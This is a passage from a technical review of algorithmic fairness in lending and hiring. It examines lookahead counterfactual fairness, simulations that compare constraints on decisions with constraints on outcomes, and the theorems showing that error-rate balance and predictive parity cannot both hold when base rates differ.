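Most of these results assume a linear causal model. When the model isn't linear, Zuo and colleagues find it hard to satisfy LCF exactly, but they prove that the gap narrows in two special cases.

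In the first (Theorem 5.3), each person has a single trait, and belonging to a group has the same effect as having more or less of it:

Y = f(U + u₀(A)).

The function f must always rise or always fall, and it must be strictly concave, so if it rises, each extra unit of the trait adds less to status than the one before. The product of f and its slope can't be negative, must be larger for people with higher status, and can change by at most some amount M per unit. Under these conditions, the predictor p₁Y̌² + p₂ + h(U) satisfies relaxed LCF if p₁ is at most 1/(ηM) and h moves in the same direction as f.

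The product determines how strongly the quadratic term makes someone respond, because the slope of Y̌² is 2Y̌ times the slope of Y̌. For f(s) = s^(2/3), the product is ⅔s^(1/3), which rises with status as required. Even a small change in the curve, to a square root, makes the theorem inapplicable because the product is then always ½. The quadratic term would move both versions of a person equally, and only diminishing returns could narrow the gap.

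In the second case (Theorem 5.4), group multiplies the features instead of adding to them, so that Xᵢ = A(αᵢUᵢ + βᵢ). The two values of A must have the same sign, and the predictor must be a function of Y̌ alone that gets steadily steeper, within a limit like the one in Theorem 5.2. The same effort affects status differently in different groups. But a person's response depends on the other group's value of A, and the effect of that response on her status depends on her own group's value. The product of these two values is the same for her and her counterfactual version, so a quadratic with the right p₁ can close the gap completely, although the theorem guarantees only that the gap narrows.

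### Differences that a lender may accept

Path-dependent LCF counts only some of the paths from group to status as unfair, as Hu and Zhang's measure does for decisions. For example, a lender might object to the effect of prejudiced employers on wages but accept differences in how much people save. The lender calculates Y̌ by changing group only along the unfair paths and leaving the other features at their actual values. The lender then uses this new Y̌ in the same quadratic predictor.

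Zuo and colleagues prove that a person then ends up with the same future status as a version of herself who differs only along the unfair paths. But that version has the wages of one group and the savings habits of the other, so comparing real members of the two groups can give a different result.

Suppose status is wages plus savings, and belonging to Group 1 adds 1 to each. A person whose traits are 0.5 and 0.2 has a status of 0.7 in Group 0 and 2.7 in Group 1. Changing only their wages to what they would be in the other group gives 1.7 in either case. If the coefficients and η are all 1 and the extra terms are zero, future status is the original status plus this 1.7, which is 2.4 in Group 0 and 4.4 in Group 1. The gap is still 2. The unfair difference in wages is gone, but the accepted difference in savings has doubled. If savings had accounted for most of the original gap, the total gap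 would have grown. Zuo and colleagues did not test the path-dependent version in their experiments.

### The experiments

Zuo and colleagues calculated every future status in these experiments by applying their assumed response rule to simulated people or existing records, so nobody actually responded to a model. They used the same rule and the same η to choose p₁, so a gap of zero confirms that they implemented the method correctly but isn't evidence that real people's statuses would become equal. The experiments are more informative about how much the method reduces accuracy.

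They compared a predictor with no fairness constraint, a counterfactually fair predictor that used only the unobserved traits, and a predictor designed for LCF. The gap here is the average difference between a person's future status and the future status she would have had in the other group.

| Data | Error, no constraint | Error, counterfactually fair | Error, LCF | Gap, no constraint | Gap, counterfactually fair | Gap, LCF |
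|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 0.036 | 0.520 | 0.064 | 1.296 | 1.296 | 0.000 |
| Law school | 0.393 | 0.496 | 0.529 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Loan applications | 13,520 | 25,960 | 27,330 | 11.751 | 11.792 | 0.001 |
| Simulated, diminishing returns | 0.012 | 0.329 | 5.298 | 1.084 | 0.932 | 0.124 |
| Simulated, group multiplies features | 0.036 | 1.400 | 1.068 | 17.480 | 11.193 | 0.000 |

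The first row comes from 1,000 simulated people with ten features and η set to 10. The LCF predictor closed the gap with an error of 0.064, much closer to the unconstrained predictor's 0.036 than to the counterfactually fair predictor's 0.520. As in the worked example, its error is lower than the counterfactually fair predictor's because Y̌ gives it information about group that the counterfactually fair predictor isn't allowed to use.

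The choice of η helped, because the more strongly people respond, the smaller p₁ has to be and the less the quadratic term distorts the predictions. With η = 10, p₁ is a tenth of what it would be with η = 1. Zuo and colleagues also varied both η and p₁ and found that they could remove most of the gap with little loss of accuracy when η was large. If people can change only slightly, a lender has to give up more accuracy to reduce the gap by the same amount.

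The law-school test used 21,791 records and Kusner and colleagues' causal model, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Zuo and colleagues drew 500 possible values of knowledge for each student and assumed that students would respond only by gaining knowledge. With p₁ = T/4, the gap fell from 0.026 to 0.013 and the error was 0.493. With p₁ = T/2, the gap fell to zero and the error was 0.529. These errors varied by about 0.05 between runs, so neither is clearly different from the counterfactually fair predictor's error of 0.496.

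But the original gap of 0.026 was tiny, about a third of one percent of the range of first-year averages in this dataset, which run from −4 to 4. Removing it raised the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) from about 0.63 to 0.73. A school would be very unlikely to accept that much extra error to remove so small a gap. The predictor also used race as an ordinary feature, so the test did not address any gap between racial groups.

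In the loan dataset, the status was the size of a person's loan, which Zuo and colleagues predicted from gender, income, a co-applicant's income, marital status and the area where the property was. Loan size depends on what someone asks for and what a bank will allow, so it is a poor substitute for ability to repay, and the dataset is less like the lending examples than it looks. The LCF predictor's squared error was about twice that of the unconstrained predictor and only slightly above that of the counterfactually fair predictor.

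The diminishing-returns case is the least encouraging. The gap fell by 88.6%, but a squared error of 5.298 means the predictions were typically wrong by about 2.3. With the groups coded 0 and 1, everyone's status in this simulation lies between about 1.0 and 2.2, so predicting 1.6 for everybody would have been far more accurate. The trained predictor may still steer people's efforts in the intended direction, but a bank couldn't use it to predict who will repay.

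### What the lender has to know

The predictor uses Y̌, which nobody can observe. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) stress in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* that even ordinary counterfactual fairness depends on unobservable outcomes, and that estimating them requires further assumptions that are far from trivial. LCF needs these assumptions too and is very sensitive to mistakes in them.

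In the worked example, belonging to Group 1 adds 1 to a person's status. If the lender believes it adds only 0.5, the lender calculates Y̌ as 1.2 for both versions of the person, so both improve equally. With the extra terms at zero, their future statuses are 1.9 and 2.9, and the gap is still 1. If the lender believes group has no effect, the statuses are 1.4 and 3.4, and the gap doubles. In general, the remaining gap is twice the lender's error about the effect of group. The predictor therefore narrows the gap in this example only if the lender's estimate is between half and one and a half times the true effect.

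Statisticians can deal with such uncertainty through partial identification, which means finding the range of answers that fit the data instead of a single answer. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses this method to measure counterfactual fairness. Its example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Race is the sensitive attribute, and one way it can affect the score is through earlier convictions. A range of possible effects may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model could be unfair. But Zuo and colleagues' predictor requires a particular value of Y̌, or a distribution of values, for each person, so a lender with only a range would still have to choose a value or distribution.

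The lender also has to know how strongly people respond. If their true step size is η* and the lender assumes η, the gap becomes |1 − η*/η| times its original size. If people respond half as strongly as the lender expects, half the gap remains. If they respond twice as strongly, the gap is its original size but with the other version ahead, and any stronger response makes it larger. The same formula applies when some of the response is gaming, because then status changes less than the lender assumed.

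Using a single step size also assumes, as equal improvability does, that everyone can make the same effort. Suppose that, in the example, the version in Group 0 can respond only half as strongly. Her future status is then 1.55, while the version in Group 1 still reaches 2.4, so the gap is 0.85, down from 1. The counterfactually fair predictor would still do worse, widening the gap to 2.

Finally, people have to know which changes will raise their predictions, and by how much. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) ran a user study to test whether people respond to a model in the way that benefits them most. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. These mistakes grew when the model had more features or more unequal weights. Some participants put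 too much effort into whichever feature started lowest.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also analysed the effects of such mistakes when a firm accepts everyone above a cut-off. Some people who could have qualified don't try, because they think the cut-off is out of reach or that they have already passed it. Others try and still fail. For LCF, misjudging the weights has much the same effect as a wrong step size. If everyone in the worked example considered U_X but ignored U_Y, the two versions would end at 1.55 and 2.05, leaving half the gap.

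Zuo and colleagues' predictor is harder to interpret than the models in that study. How much a person gains from an extra unit of effort depends on the status she would have had in another group, which she can't look up. The lender could publish how much each person gains per unit of effort, but would then have to explain why two applicants with the same traits gain different amounts from the same course.

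The response rule also leaves out how the decision affects a person. The definition of LCF covers the harm from a loan that someone can't repay, but the theorems about the quadratic predictor don't, because in them people respond only to the slope of the prediction. If a bank refused a loan to the worse-off version of a person and lent to the other version, it could reopen a gap that the responses had closed.

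### Follow-up work

A bank that approves everyone above a cut-off also gives people different incentives from those in Zuo and colleagues' response rule. Two of the LCF researchers, Zuo and Khalili, later studied this case in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026). They assume that people raise their scores to the cut-off if approval is worth the effort to them, and otherwise do nothing.

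In Zuo and Khalili's credit-score experiment, approval is worth 1 and raising a score by d costs 100d². Someone 0.09 below the cut-off can reach it at a cost of 0.81, so she raises her score and gets the loan. For someone 0.11 below, the cost would be 1.21, more than approval is worth, so she doesn't try and the bank turns her down. The two applicants are nearly identical, but they incur different costs and get different decisions. Zuo and Khalili prove that, if the score changes enough when the features do, any fixed cut-off treats some similar people very differently in this way.

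The proposed solution is to draw the cut-off at random from a range, so that the chance of approval rises gradually with a person's score. The lender limits how likely any one cut-off can be, then uses linear programming to find the most accurate distribution within that limit. On the credit data, this reduced the largest difference in approval chances between two people, relative to how different they were, from 4.421 to 0.100. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law-school records, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, a limit of 1 reduced the same ratio from 3.164 to 0.561, but the F1 score fell from 0.680 to 0.587.

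This work treats similar people more fairly, both in the decisions they receive and in the effort they need to qualify, but it doesn't equalise their future status. Zuo and Khalili measure accuracy by checking decisions made after people respond against their original statuses, so even real improvement would not count. The difference in approval rates between Black and white borrowers was 0.355 with both the fixed cut-off and the most gradual random one.

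A lender could also help people directly instead of changing how it makes predictions. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, keep the decision model fixed and give each person a plan of changes to make over several rounds, such as taking training courses for job seekers who don't yet qualify. They use a causal model to estimate how changing one feature will affect the others, and a shared budget limits the total help available. They prove that if help has diminishing returns and certain other assumptions hold, spreading it over time is never worse than saving it all for the last round.

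This method avoids some of the difficulties with LCF. The lender doesn't have to distort its predictions to create incentives, and people don't have to guess what would help them. But Gumucio and Zhang no longer compare two versions of the same person. Instead, they measure long-term fairness by how far apart the two groups' distributions of features are, so a plan could succeed on their measure while some people remained worse off because of their group. They tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, so it is also unknown whether real people would follow the plans.

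## Do constraints on outcomes work better than constraints on decisions?

A bank that wants its customers to end up equal could limit the gap in their wealth or ability to repay. Or it could limit the gap in its own decisions and expect its customers' circumstances to become equal as a result. Researchers have compared the two rules on simulated borrowers because they can't make a real bank lend under each one for thirty years.

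### Equal opportunity over many rounds

An early example, *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020), extended Liu and colleagues' lending model from one round to many. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes two versions of the bank. One sets its cut-off scores for profit alone, and the other must also satisfy equal opportunity in every round. Borrowers can apply again, with scores that their earlier loans have raised or lowered.

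The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. More of that group's borrowers defaulted, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under the profit-seeking bank. But the group also received more loans, so which bank treated it better depends on whether we judge by loans or credit scores. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) reports that, in a similar simulation, profit-seeking lenders approved a high share of applicants from the better-off group who would have repaid, but a smaller share of such applicants from the disadvantaged group.

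D'Amour and colleagues also found that equal opportunity in every round doesn't produce equal opportunity overall. These invented figures show how that can happen.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: loans to applicants who would repay | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Year 2: loans to applicants who would repay | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Both years | 74 of 100 (74%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

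The bank treats the groups alike in each year, but most of Group 1's good applicants applied in the year when it was strict.

A lender could instead aim for equal opportunity in the population that its own lending eventually produces. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) compared such a lender with short-sighted ones over 200 steps. The short-sighted lenders had to give up either fairness or profit. The far-sighted one kept unfairness close to zero and earned only a little less than the short-sighted lender that ignored fairness. Some problems with constraints on decisions may therefore come from applying them one round at a time.

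*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the comparison between a profit-seeking bank and an equal-opportunity bank depends on a simulation's settings. The study used the American credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used. It varied how many points a borrower gained by repaying (8 to 20) or lost by defaulting (16 to 40), how much the bank lost from a default, and how strongly scores reacted to decisions. Together with the choice of bank, these settings gave 768 combinations. The study simulated each one repeatedly until its average result was stable, which took 6,844 runs in total.

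The choice of bank explained about three quarters of the variation in long-term fairness, and the profit-seeking bank was fairer. On average, its worst rise in unfairness was about 2.5 percentage points smaller than the equal-opportunity bank's. The equal-opportunity bank did better when it had more to lose from a default, because it then lent more cautiously. The size of the potential loss made almost no difference for the profit-seeking bank.

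But She and colleagues measured unfairness here by the gap in approval rates, and counted only how far it rose above its starting value. So a bank whose gap went from 30 points to 32 would score better than one whose gap went from 5 to 10, even though it left the groups less equal. The result also concerns later decisions rather than borrowers' status. When they looked at the gap in average credit scores, they found that a bank had to give up some profit to limit the gap's growth.

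They point out that their result agrees with Liu and colleagues' theory. This is weak confirmation, because they used the same credit data and took their lending rules from D'Amour and colleagues. Neither simulation included a bank that tried to equalise borrowers' circumstances directly.

### Penalising the wealth gap

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women using a dataset of American incomes. Each started with between $10,000 and $200,000 in wealth, and men started $13,200 richer on average. A typical loan is about $30,000. If the borrower repays, she gains 17% of the loan from investing it and the bank earns 18% in interest. If she defaults, the bank loses the loan and her wealth stays the same.

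Unlike in the earlier simulations, people apply more often when their group is richer than average and when the bank has recently approved its members. If the bank keeps refusing a group, its members apply less often, so the bank learns less about them.

The lender learned its policy by trial and error, using an algorithm that accounts for how the policy changes the population. It trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 lending rounds each. Palit and colleagues then deployed it for another 3,000 episodes, during which it continued to learn and people kept the wealth they had gained. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

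They gave the lender a reward that combined profit with one of three fairness goals, and applied each goal either to the groups' wealth or to their true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan, and equal opportunity requires it to be the same in both groups. Wealth gaps in the table are in thousands of dollars, and profits are in the simulation's millions.

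| Fairness goal | Applied to wealth: final wealth gap | Applied to wealth: profit | Applied to true positive rates: final wealth gap | Applied to true positive rates: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap between groups | 46.5 | 4.91 | 1,086.8 | 7.44 |
| Better result for the worse-off group | 3,081.9 | 1.27 | 207.9 | 6.71 |
| Higher total for both groups | 1,956.0 | 4.72 | 535.2 | 6.76 |

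A lender that maximised only profit earned 7.50 and left a wealth gap of 1,181.2. Penalising the gap in true positive rates barely reduced the wealth gap. Penalising the wealth gap directly almost eliminated the difference in how fast men and women grew richer, and the lender still made about two thirds of the maximum profit.

The remaining gap of $46,500 is larger than the initial $13,200, but by then the average person had gained roughly $770,000, and men's wealth had grown only 4.5% more than women's.

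### Why the constraint on decisions stopped binding

In the experiment with true positive rates, the lender adjusted the weight of the penalty after every episode, raising it if the gap was above 10 percentage points and lowering it if the gap was below. The weight started at 0.5. Suppose the gap is 2 points. That is 80% below the limit, so the lender lowers the weight by a tenth of that, or 0.08. If the gap stays at 2 points, the weight reaches its minimum after seven episodes, and from then on the lender maximises only profit.

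In the simulation, the lender learned to approve creditworthy men and women at similar rates in fewer than 40 of the 3,000 episodes, after which it had nothing left to correct. By the end it was approving about 65% of applications from each group, but men had filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. The average man received 318 loans and the average woman 80.

Equal opportunity covers only people who apply. Men started out richer, so they applied more, which brought them more loans, more wealth and more applications. Fewer and fewer women applied, even though their approval rate stayed level with men's.

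The lender had to keep working to stay within the limit on the wealth gap, because whenever it returned to maximising profit, the richer group began to pull ahead and the penalty mattered again. When the penalty's weight was adjustable, it was at its maximum in about half of all episodes.

Penalising the wealth gap also spread loans more widely. About 1% of men and 1% of women never received one, compared with 24% and 21% under the penalty on true positive rates.

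### One outcome goal out of three

Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders must measure fairness by outcomes instead of decisions to achieve long-term equality. Their table doesn't support a claim that broad, because the other two goals left larger wealth gaps when applied to wealth than when applied to true positive rates.

The comparison is less lopsided than the table suggests, because Palit and colleagues averaged each group's wealth over the ten runs before calculating the gap. A run in which men finished far ahead could therefore cancel one in which women did. For the gap of 207.9, the standard deviation between runs was 1,328.7, so a typical run probably ended with men or women about $1 million ahead. Helping the group with less wealth still did much worse, with a gap of 3,081.9 that hardly varied between runs.

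The goal of helping the poorer group failed because it did nothing to limit that group's lead once it overtook the other. The lender favoured women at first, and they soon became the richer group. It then settled into approving almost everyone. Women applied more, so they got further ahead, and the average woman ended up with 790 loans while the average man had 80. The goal of raising total wealth has a simpler flaw, since it counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. Only the penalty on the gap discouraged the lender from letting either group get ahead.

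That penalty also did well with other learning methods. Palit and colleagues tried two standard algorithms that don't model the population's response. Applying the penalty to wealth instead of true positive rates cut the gap from 3,155 to 745 with one algorithm and from 1,511 to 8 with the other. The second algorithm also earned slightly more profit than the lender in the table. Palit and colleagues set it aside because it chose nearly the same cut-off under most of the goals, but its result counts against their view that a lender has to anticipate people's responses to achieve equality.

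The wealth gap of 46.5 and profit of 4.91 million are also the best version of the result. They come from a fixed penalty weight of 1.87, which Palit and colleagues chose after comparing how the adjustable weights behaved in training. With an adjustable weight, like the one used for the penalty on true positive rates, the wealth gap was 71.9 and profit was only 1.30 million. Calculating the gap separately for each run before averaging raises the 71.9 to 252. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response, this average rose to 1,201, and the gap stayed under control in only some runs.

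A fixed weight would probably not have made the penalty on true positive rates effective, because the penalty is zero once those rates are equal, whatever its weight.

The simulation is therefore good evidence for the narrower claim that if having more wealth helps a group gain still more, a lender has to keep correcting for the wealth gap, and treating applicants equally isn't enough. A target for the gap also needs a second target, because a bank that refused everybody kept the gap at its initial $13,200, well below the $46,500 left by the lender in the table.

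### When a fairer lender also loses less

The lender in Palit and colleagues' work gave up a third of its possible profit for equality. Valdrighi and colleagues looked for cases where greater fairness costs a lender nothing. They kept the constraint on decisions and studied how it affects the lender's later business.

Their lender chooses a cut-off for each group by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

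where the fairness weight λ runs from 0 to 1. On the original applicants, a higher weight never reduces the lender's loss. Valdrighi and colleagues then measured both quantities again on the applicants as each policy had changed them. Sometimes a fairer policy was now at least as good on both and better on one. In such a case the lower weight had been a poor choice for everyone, and they say that the fairer policy dominates it.

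Suppose a bank gains 1 from a repayment and loses 5 from a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with an 83.3% chance of repaying. An applicant with an 82% chance costs it 0.08 on average. If she repays, her score rises and her chance might become 90%, so the bank would gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average from her next loan. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Since 82% of such applicants repay, lending to them in the first round earns the bank about 0.33 per person in the second, while refusing them would earn it nothing.

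Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this makes very low fairness weights a mistake under what they call Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls. This definition measures unfairness by the burden on whichever group is worse off, such as its rejection rate, so the bank can reduce unfairness only by approving more people. The main condition is that someone at the break-even point must, on average, cost the bank less afterward if it lends to her than if it refuses her. If the bank counts only profits and losses on the loans it makes, this condition holds whenever repayment raises scores.

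To see how large the effect might be, they simulated 500,000 Black and white applicants from the same American credit data, with the payoffs of 1 and −5. A borrower lost 150 points for a default, and an applicant lost 50 for a refusal. They tried three values for repayment and 200 fairness weights.

| Rise in score after repayment | Minimum fairness weight | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
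|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

A fairer policy dominated every weight below the minimum. The most profitable cut-off for Black applicants before deployment was about 655, and the cut-off for white applicants stayed at about 600 throughout. The more a repaid loan helps a borrower, the further it pays the bank to lower its cut-off.

The weight of 0.19 depends on the units, so we shouldn't read it as a recommendation for real banks. If each rejection counted as a burden of 2 instead of 1, the same policy would have a weight of about 0.10.

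The comparison also leaves out the bank's losses in the first round. The bank loses 0.5 on average by lending to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying. If repayment raised her chance to 85%, her second loan would be worth 0.1, or 0.075 after allowing for the chance that she defaults on the first. The comparison treats this as a gain for the bank, although the bank loses 0.425 on average over the two rounds. At the break-even point, the bank loses almost nothing on the first loan, so a slightly fairer policy would still be profitable over both rounds, but the minimum weights would probably be lower if first-round losses were counted.

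"Fairer" also doesn't mean that borrowers are better off in every respect. Valdrighi and colleagues measured the burden on applicants by how many the bank rejected. If credit scores rise 75 points after a repayment and fall 150 after a default, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations, a bank could lower its rejection rate by lending to people whose scores would fall on average. And if a repaid loan only reveals that someone was already reliable, the bank earns as much from her next loan as it would if the first had made her more reliable, but her status hasn't changed.

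### When fairness means fewer loans

The result weakens under egalitarian fairness, which measures the difference between the groups' rejection rates. A bank can shrink that difference by approving more Black applicants or by rejecting more white ones, and in the simulation it did both. At a weight near 0.4, the cut-off for white applicants had risen from about 600 to 700.

The bank was then turning away white applicants who would have earned it money and become better customers after repaying. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so this loss outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants. The bank's later loss was lowest at a weight of zero. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a fairer policy can still dominate under egalitarian fairness, but only if the gain on the disadvantaged group exceeds the loss on the other. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the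 other, since that would open a gap in the opposite direction.

### Better accuracy from less creditworthy borrowers

So far we have measured the lender's loss in money. If we measure it in prediction errors instead, a lender can appear to improve because its borrowers have become less able to repay.

Suppose an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying a loan, and the bank considers lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would repay equally bad errors. If the bank refuses her both now and next time, its chance of an error next time is 45%. Now suppose a fairness rule leads the bank to lend to her this time. If she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan stays at 45%, but if she defaults, it falls to 10%.

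| Result of the first loan | Probability | Her chance of repaying next time | Bank's next decision | Chance that the decision is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She repays | 45% | 45% | Lend | 55% |
| She defaults | 55% | 10% | Refuse | 10% |

On average, the bank's chance of an error next time falls from 45% to about 30%. Her chance of repaying falls from 45% to about 26%. The bank has become more accurate because it has made an uncertain applicant less likely to repay, so it can refuse her with less risk of being wrong.

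Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in an extreme case where a default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and nothing could raise it. As the fairness weight rose, Black applicants became less creditworthy and the bank's accuracy improved, so low weights again looked like a mistake. But when they measured the loss in money, a higher weight never helped the bank. Better accuracy after a lender adopts a fairness rule therefore doesn't show that the rule helped anyone.

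### Why the simulations disagree

In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation and in *FairSense*, the profit-seeking lender was better for equality than the lender with a constraint on decisions. In *Simulating Eutopia* the two were about equally bad, and in Valdrighi and colleagues' main experiment the profit-seeking lender was worse for both sides. Differences between the models can explain why the results conflict.

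| Simulation | Effect of a default on the borrower | Who applies later | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues | Score falls | A fixed pool of applicants | Many rounds |
| She and colleagues | Score falls by 16 to 40 points | Unaffected by past approvals | Many rounds |
| Palit and colleagues | None | More people from richer and recently approved groups | 600,000 rounds |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Score falls by 150 points | Everyone | One further round |

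Where defaults hurt borrowers, a rule that increases lending can do harm, and a cautious profit-seeking bank avoids some of it. In Palit and colleagues' simulation, this harm can't occur because a default never makes a borrower poorer. Borrowers' chance of defaulting is also fixed, ranging from 5% for the richest members of each group to 25% for the poorest, so the two sexes are equally able to repay throughout. The simulation's result is about wealth, and extending it to ability to repay requires a further assumption.

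If a default instead cost the borrower as much as the loan, a loan would benefit her on average only if her risk of default was below about 14.5%. Just over half of the people in each group have a higher risk than that. The lender with the adjustable penalty on wealth approved three quarters of all applications, so many of its loans would then have made people poorer. The lender with the fixed weight chose safer borrowers and might keep its advantage, but Palit and colleagues did not test this.

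The effect of a constraint on decisions also depends on who applies. If the same people apply whatever the bank does, treating applicants equally comes close to treating the groups equally. But when applications depend on wealth and past approvals, a bank can treat applicants equally and lend four times as much to men as to women. Some constraints on decisions can still help. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, applicants can stop applying if they feel that the bank is unfair, and a bank with a causal fairness constraint kept both groups applying and had less long-term unfairness.

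The length of a simulation alone can determine the result. Under Palit and colleagues' penalty on true positive rates, the wealth gap stayed below $150,000 for the first 900 episodes. By then the average person had probably taken about 60 loans of $30,000, more than most people take in a lifetime. The gap passed $1 million only much later. Over a realistic number of loans, the choice between the two penalties would have mattered far less. By contrast, Valdrighi and colleagues follow borrowers for only one further round, which is too short to show whether the bank's gains last or whether some borrowers default repeatedly.

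Running more simulations can't settle which of these assumptions is right. The researchers did not check their model against the real world, and they note that a full check would mean running a lending system under every setting, including those expected to harm people. Their method can still show a bank which assumptions matter most and therefore what to measure. Here the bank would need records of real applicants to find out how much a default harms a borrower and whether a refusal stops people from applying again.

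## Is unequal treatment now an acceptable price for equal status later?

Suppose a bank had such records and knew how applicants would respond to any policy. If one group starts ahead and both groups respond in the same way, treating them alike will usually leave the gap unchanged. To close it, the bank has to treat the groups differently at some stage. It could give them different scores, as the predictors for lookahead counterfactual fairness do. It could also set different cut-offs, or offer one group better terms on the same loan.

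Closing the gap would also help people who care only about fair decisions. It would end much of the conflict between demographic parity and equal opportunity, and make two other popular tests compatible.

### Two tests that unequal groups can't both pass

The first test, error-rate balance, extends equal opportunity to people whose status is bad. Reliable applicants must have the same approval rate in each group, and so must unreliable applicants. The second test, predictive parity, requires the borrowers a bank approves to repay at the same rate in each group.

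In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 applicants in Group 0 can repay, compared with 40 of the 100 in Group 1. Suppose the bank now lends to 80% of the applicants who can repay and 20% of those who can't.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people able to repay | 64 | 32 |
| Loans to people unable to repay | 4 | 12 |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 94% | 73% |

The error rates are equal, but approved applicants are much less likely to repay in Group 1. The bank could fix this by lending to only 2 of the 60 people in Group 1 who can't repay. Then 32 of its 34 borrowers there would repay, or 94%, the same as in Group 0. But it would approve 3% of the applicants who can't repay in Group 1 and 20% in Group 0. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes this compromise, in which equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold if the groups' false positive rates differ.

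Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In lending, the base rate p is the share of the group able to repay. PPV is the share of borrowers who repay, FPR is the share of unreliable applicants who get loans, and FNR is the share of reliable applicants who don't. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR has to differ too.

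A short proof in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) shows why a better model generally can't satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity when two groups have different base rates. The proof sorts each group into four boxes by whether people are able to repay and whether the bank approves them. Error-rate balance requires both groups to have the same ratio of approvals to refusals among the able, and likewise among the unable. Predictive parity, applied to refusals as well, requires them to have the same ratio of able to unable people among the approved, and likewise among the refused. Because the four shares add up to 1, these ratios determine every share, so the two groups must have the same base rate. The proof fails only if at least two boxes are empty, as they are when the bank predicts perfectly.

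In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem for models that give probabilities. The only exceptions are again perfect prediction and equal base rates, and a model that nearly passes all the tests must be close to one of them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) warns against misreading such results, because equal base rates make it possible for a model to pass both tests but don't guarantee that it will.

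This work grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings came true equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and equal predictive value, Chouldechova's equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even if the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each group.

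### A policy that changes the base rates

These theorems treat base rates as fixed. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, look for policies that make base rates equal across groups. Their main example is an employer whose workers acquire skills if doing so improves their chance of being hired enough to justify the effort. They seek one policy that makes the groups equally productive and ensures that the employer's later decisions satisfy demographic parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity.

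An employer that hires by a cut-off on a single interview score can't equalize both error rates and productivity between two groups if one starts with lower skills or finds it harder to improve. Somerstep and colleagues prove that using the same cut-off for everyone won't make such groups equally productive. But equal error rates require the same cut-off, because the interview is equally informative about both groups.

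An employer who scores several skills separately has more options. Suppose applicants have a training score, which they can raise, and a reasoning score, which they can't. Reasoning averages 1 in both groups, while training averages 1 in Group 0 and 0 in Group 1. The burden on applicants grows with the square of their effort, so each point of weight the employer puts on training leads them to raise their training score by 1.

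| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on training | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Average training before | 1 | 0 |
| Average training after | 2 | 2 |
| Average hiring score after | 5 | 5 |

The larger weight on training gives Group 1 a reason to catch up. It would also push Group 1's hiring scores above Group 0's, so the employer offsets it by putting less weight on reasoning, a change that affects nobody's effort. To pass every test, the groups must match not only in their average scores but also in the spread of the scores and their connection with productivity. The employer therefore needs to consider quite a few skills, including some that people can't change. Somerstep and colleagues prove that with enough of them many suitable policies exist, assuming that skills follow a bell curve and that the groups differ either in starting skills or in costs, but not both.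 In a simulation where the groups differed in both, their method still came close to passing the tests.

Somerstep and colleagues present this as reform without unequal treatment, meaning that approval rates, error rates and predictive values are equal across groups. But if treatment includes how each person is scored, the policies do treat people unequally. In the example, an applicant with 3 for training and 1 for reasoning gets a hiring score of 6 in Group 0 and 7 in Group 1. When the groups start with different skills and have the same costs, identical weights can never make them equal in this model, because everyone would improve by the same amount. They recommend their approach for places where unequal treatment is illegal, but a law against scoring people by group would forbid these policies.

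### Different consequences for the same decision

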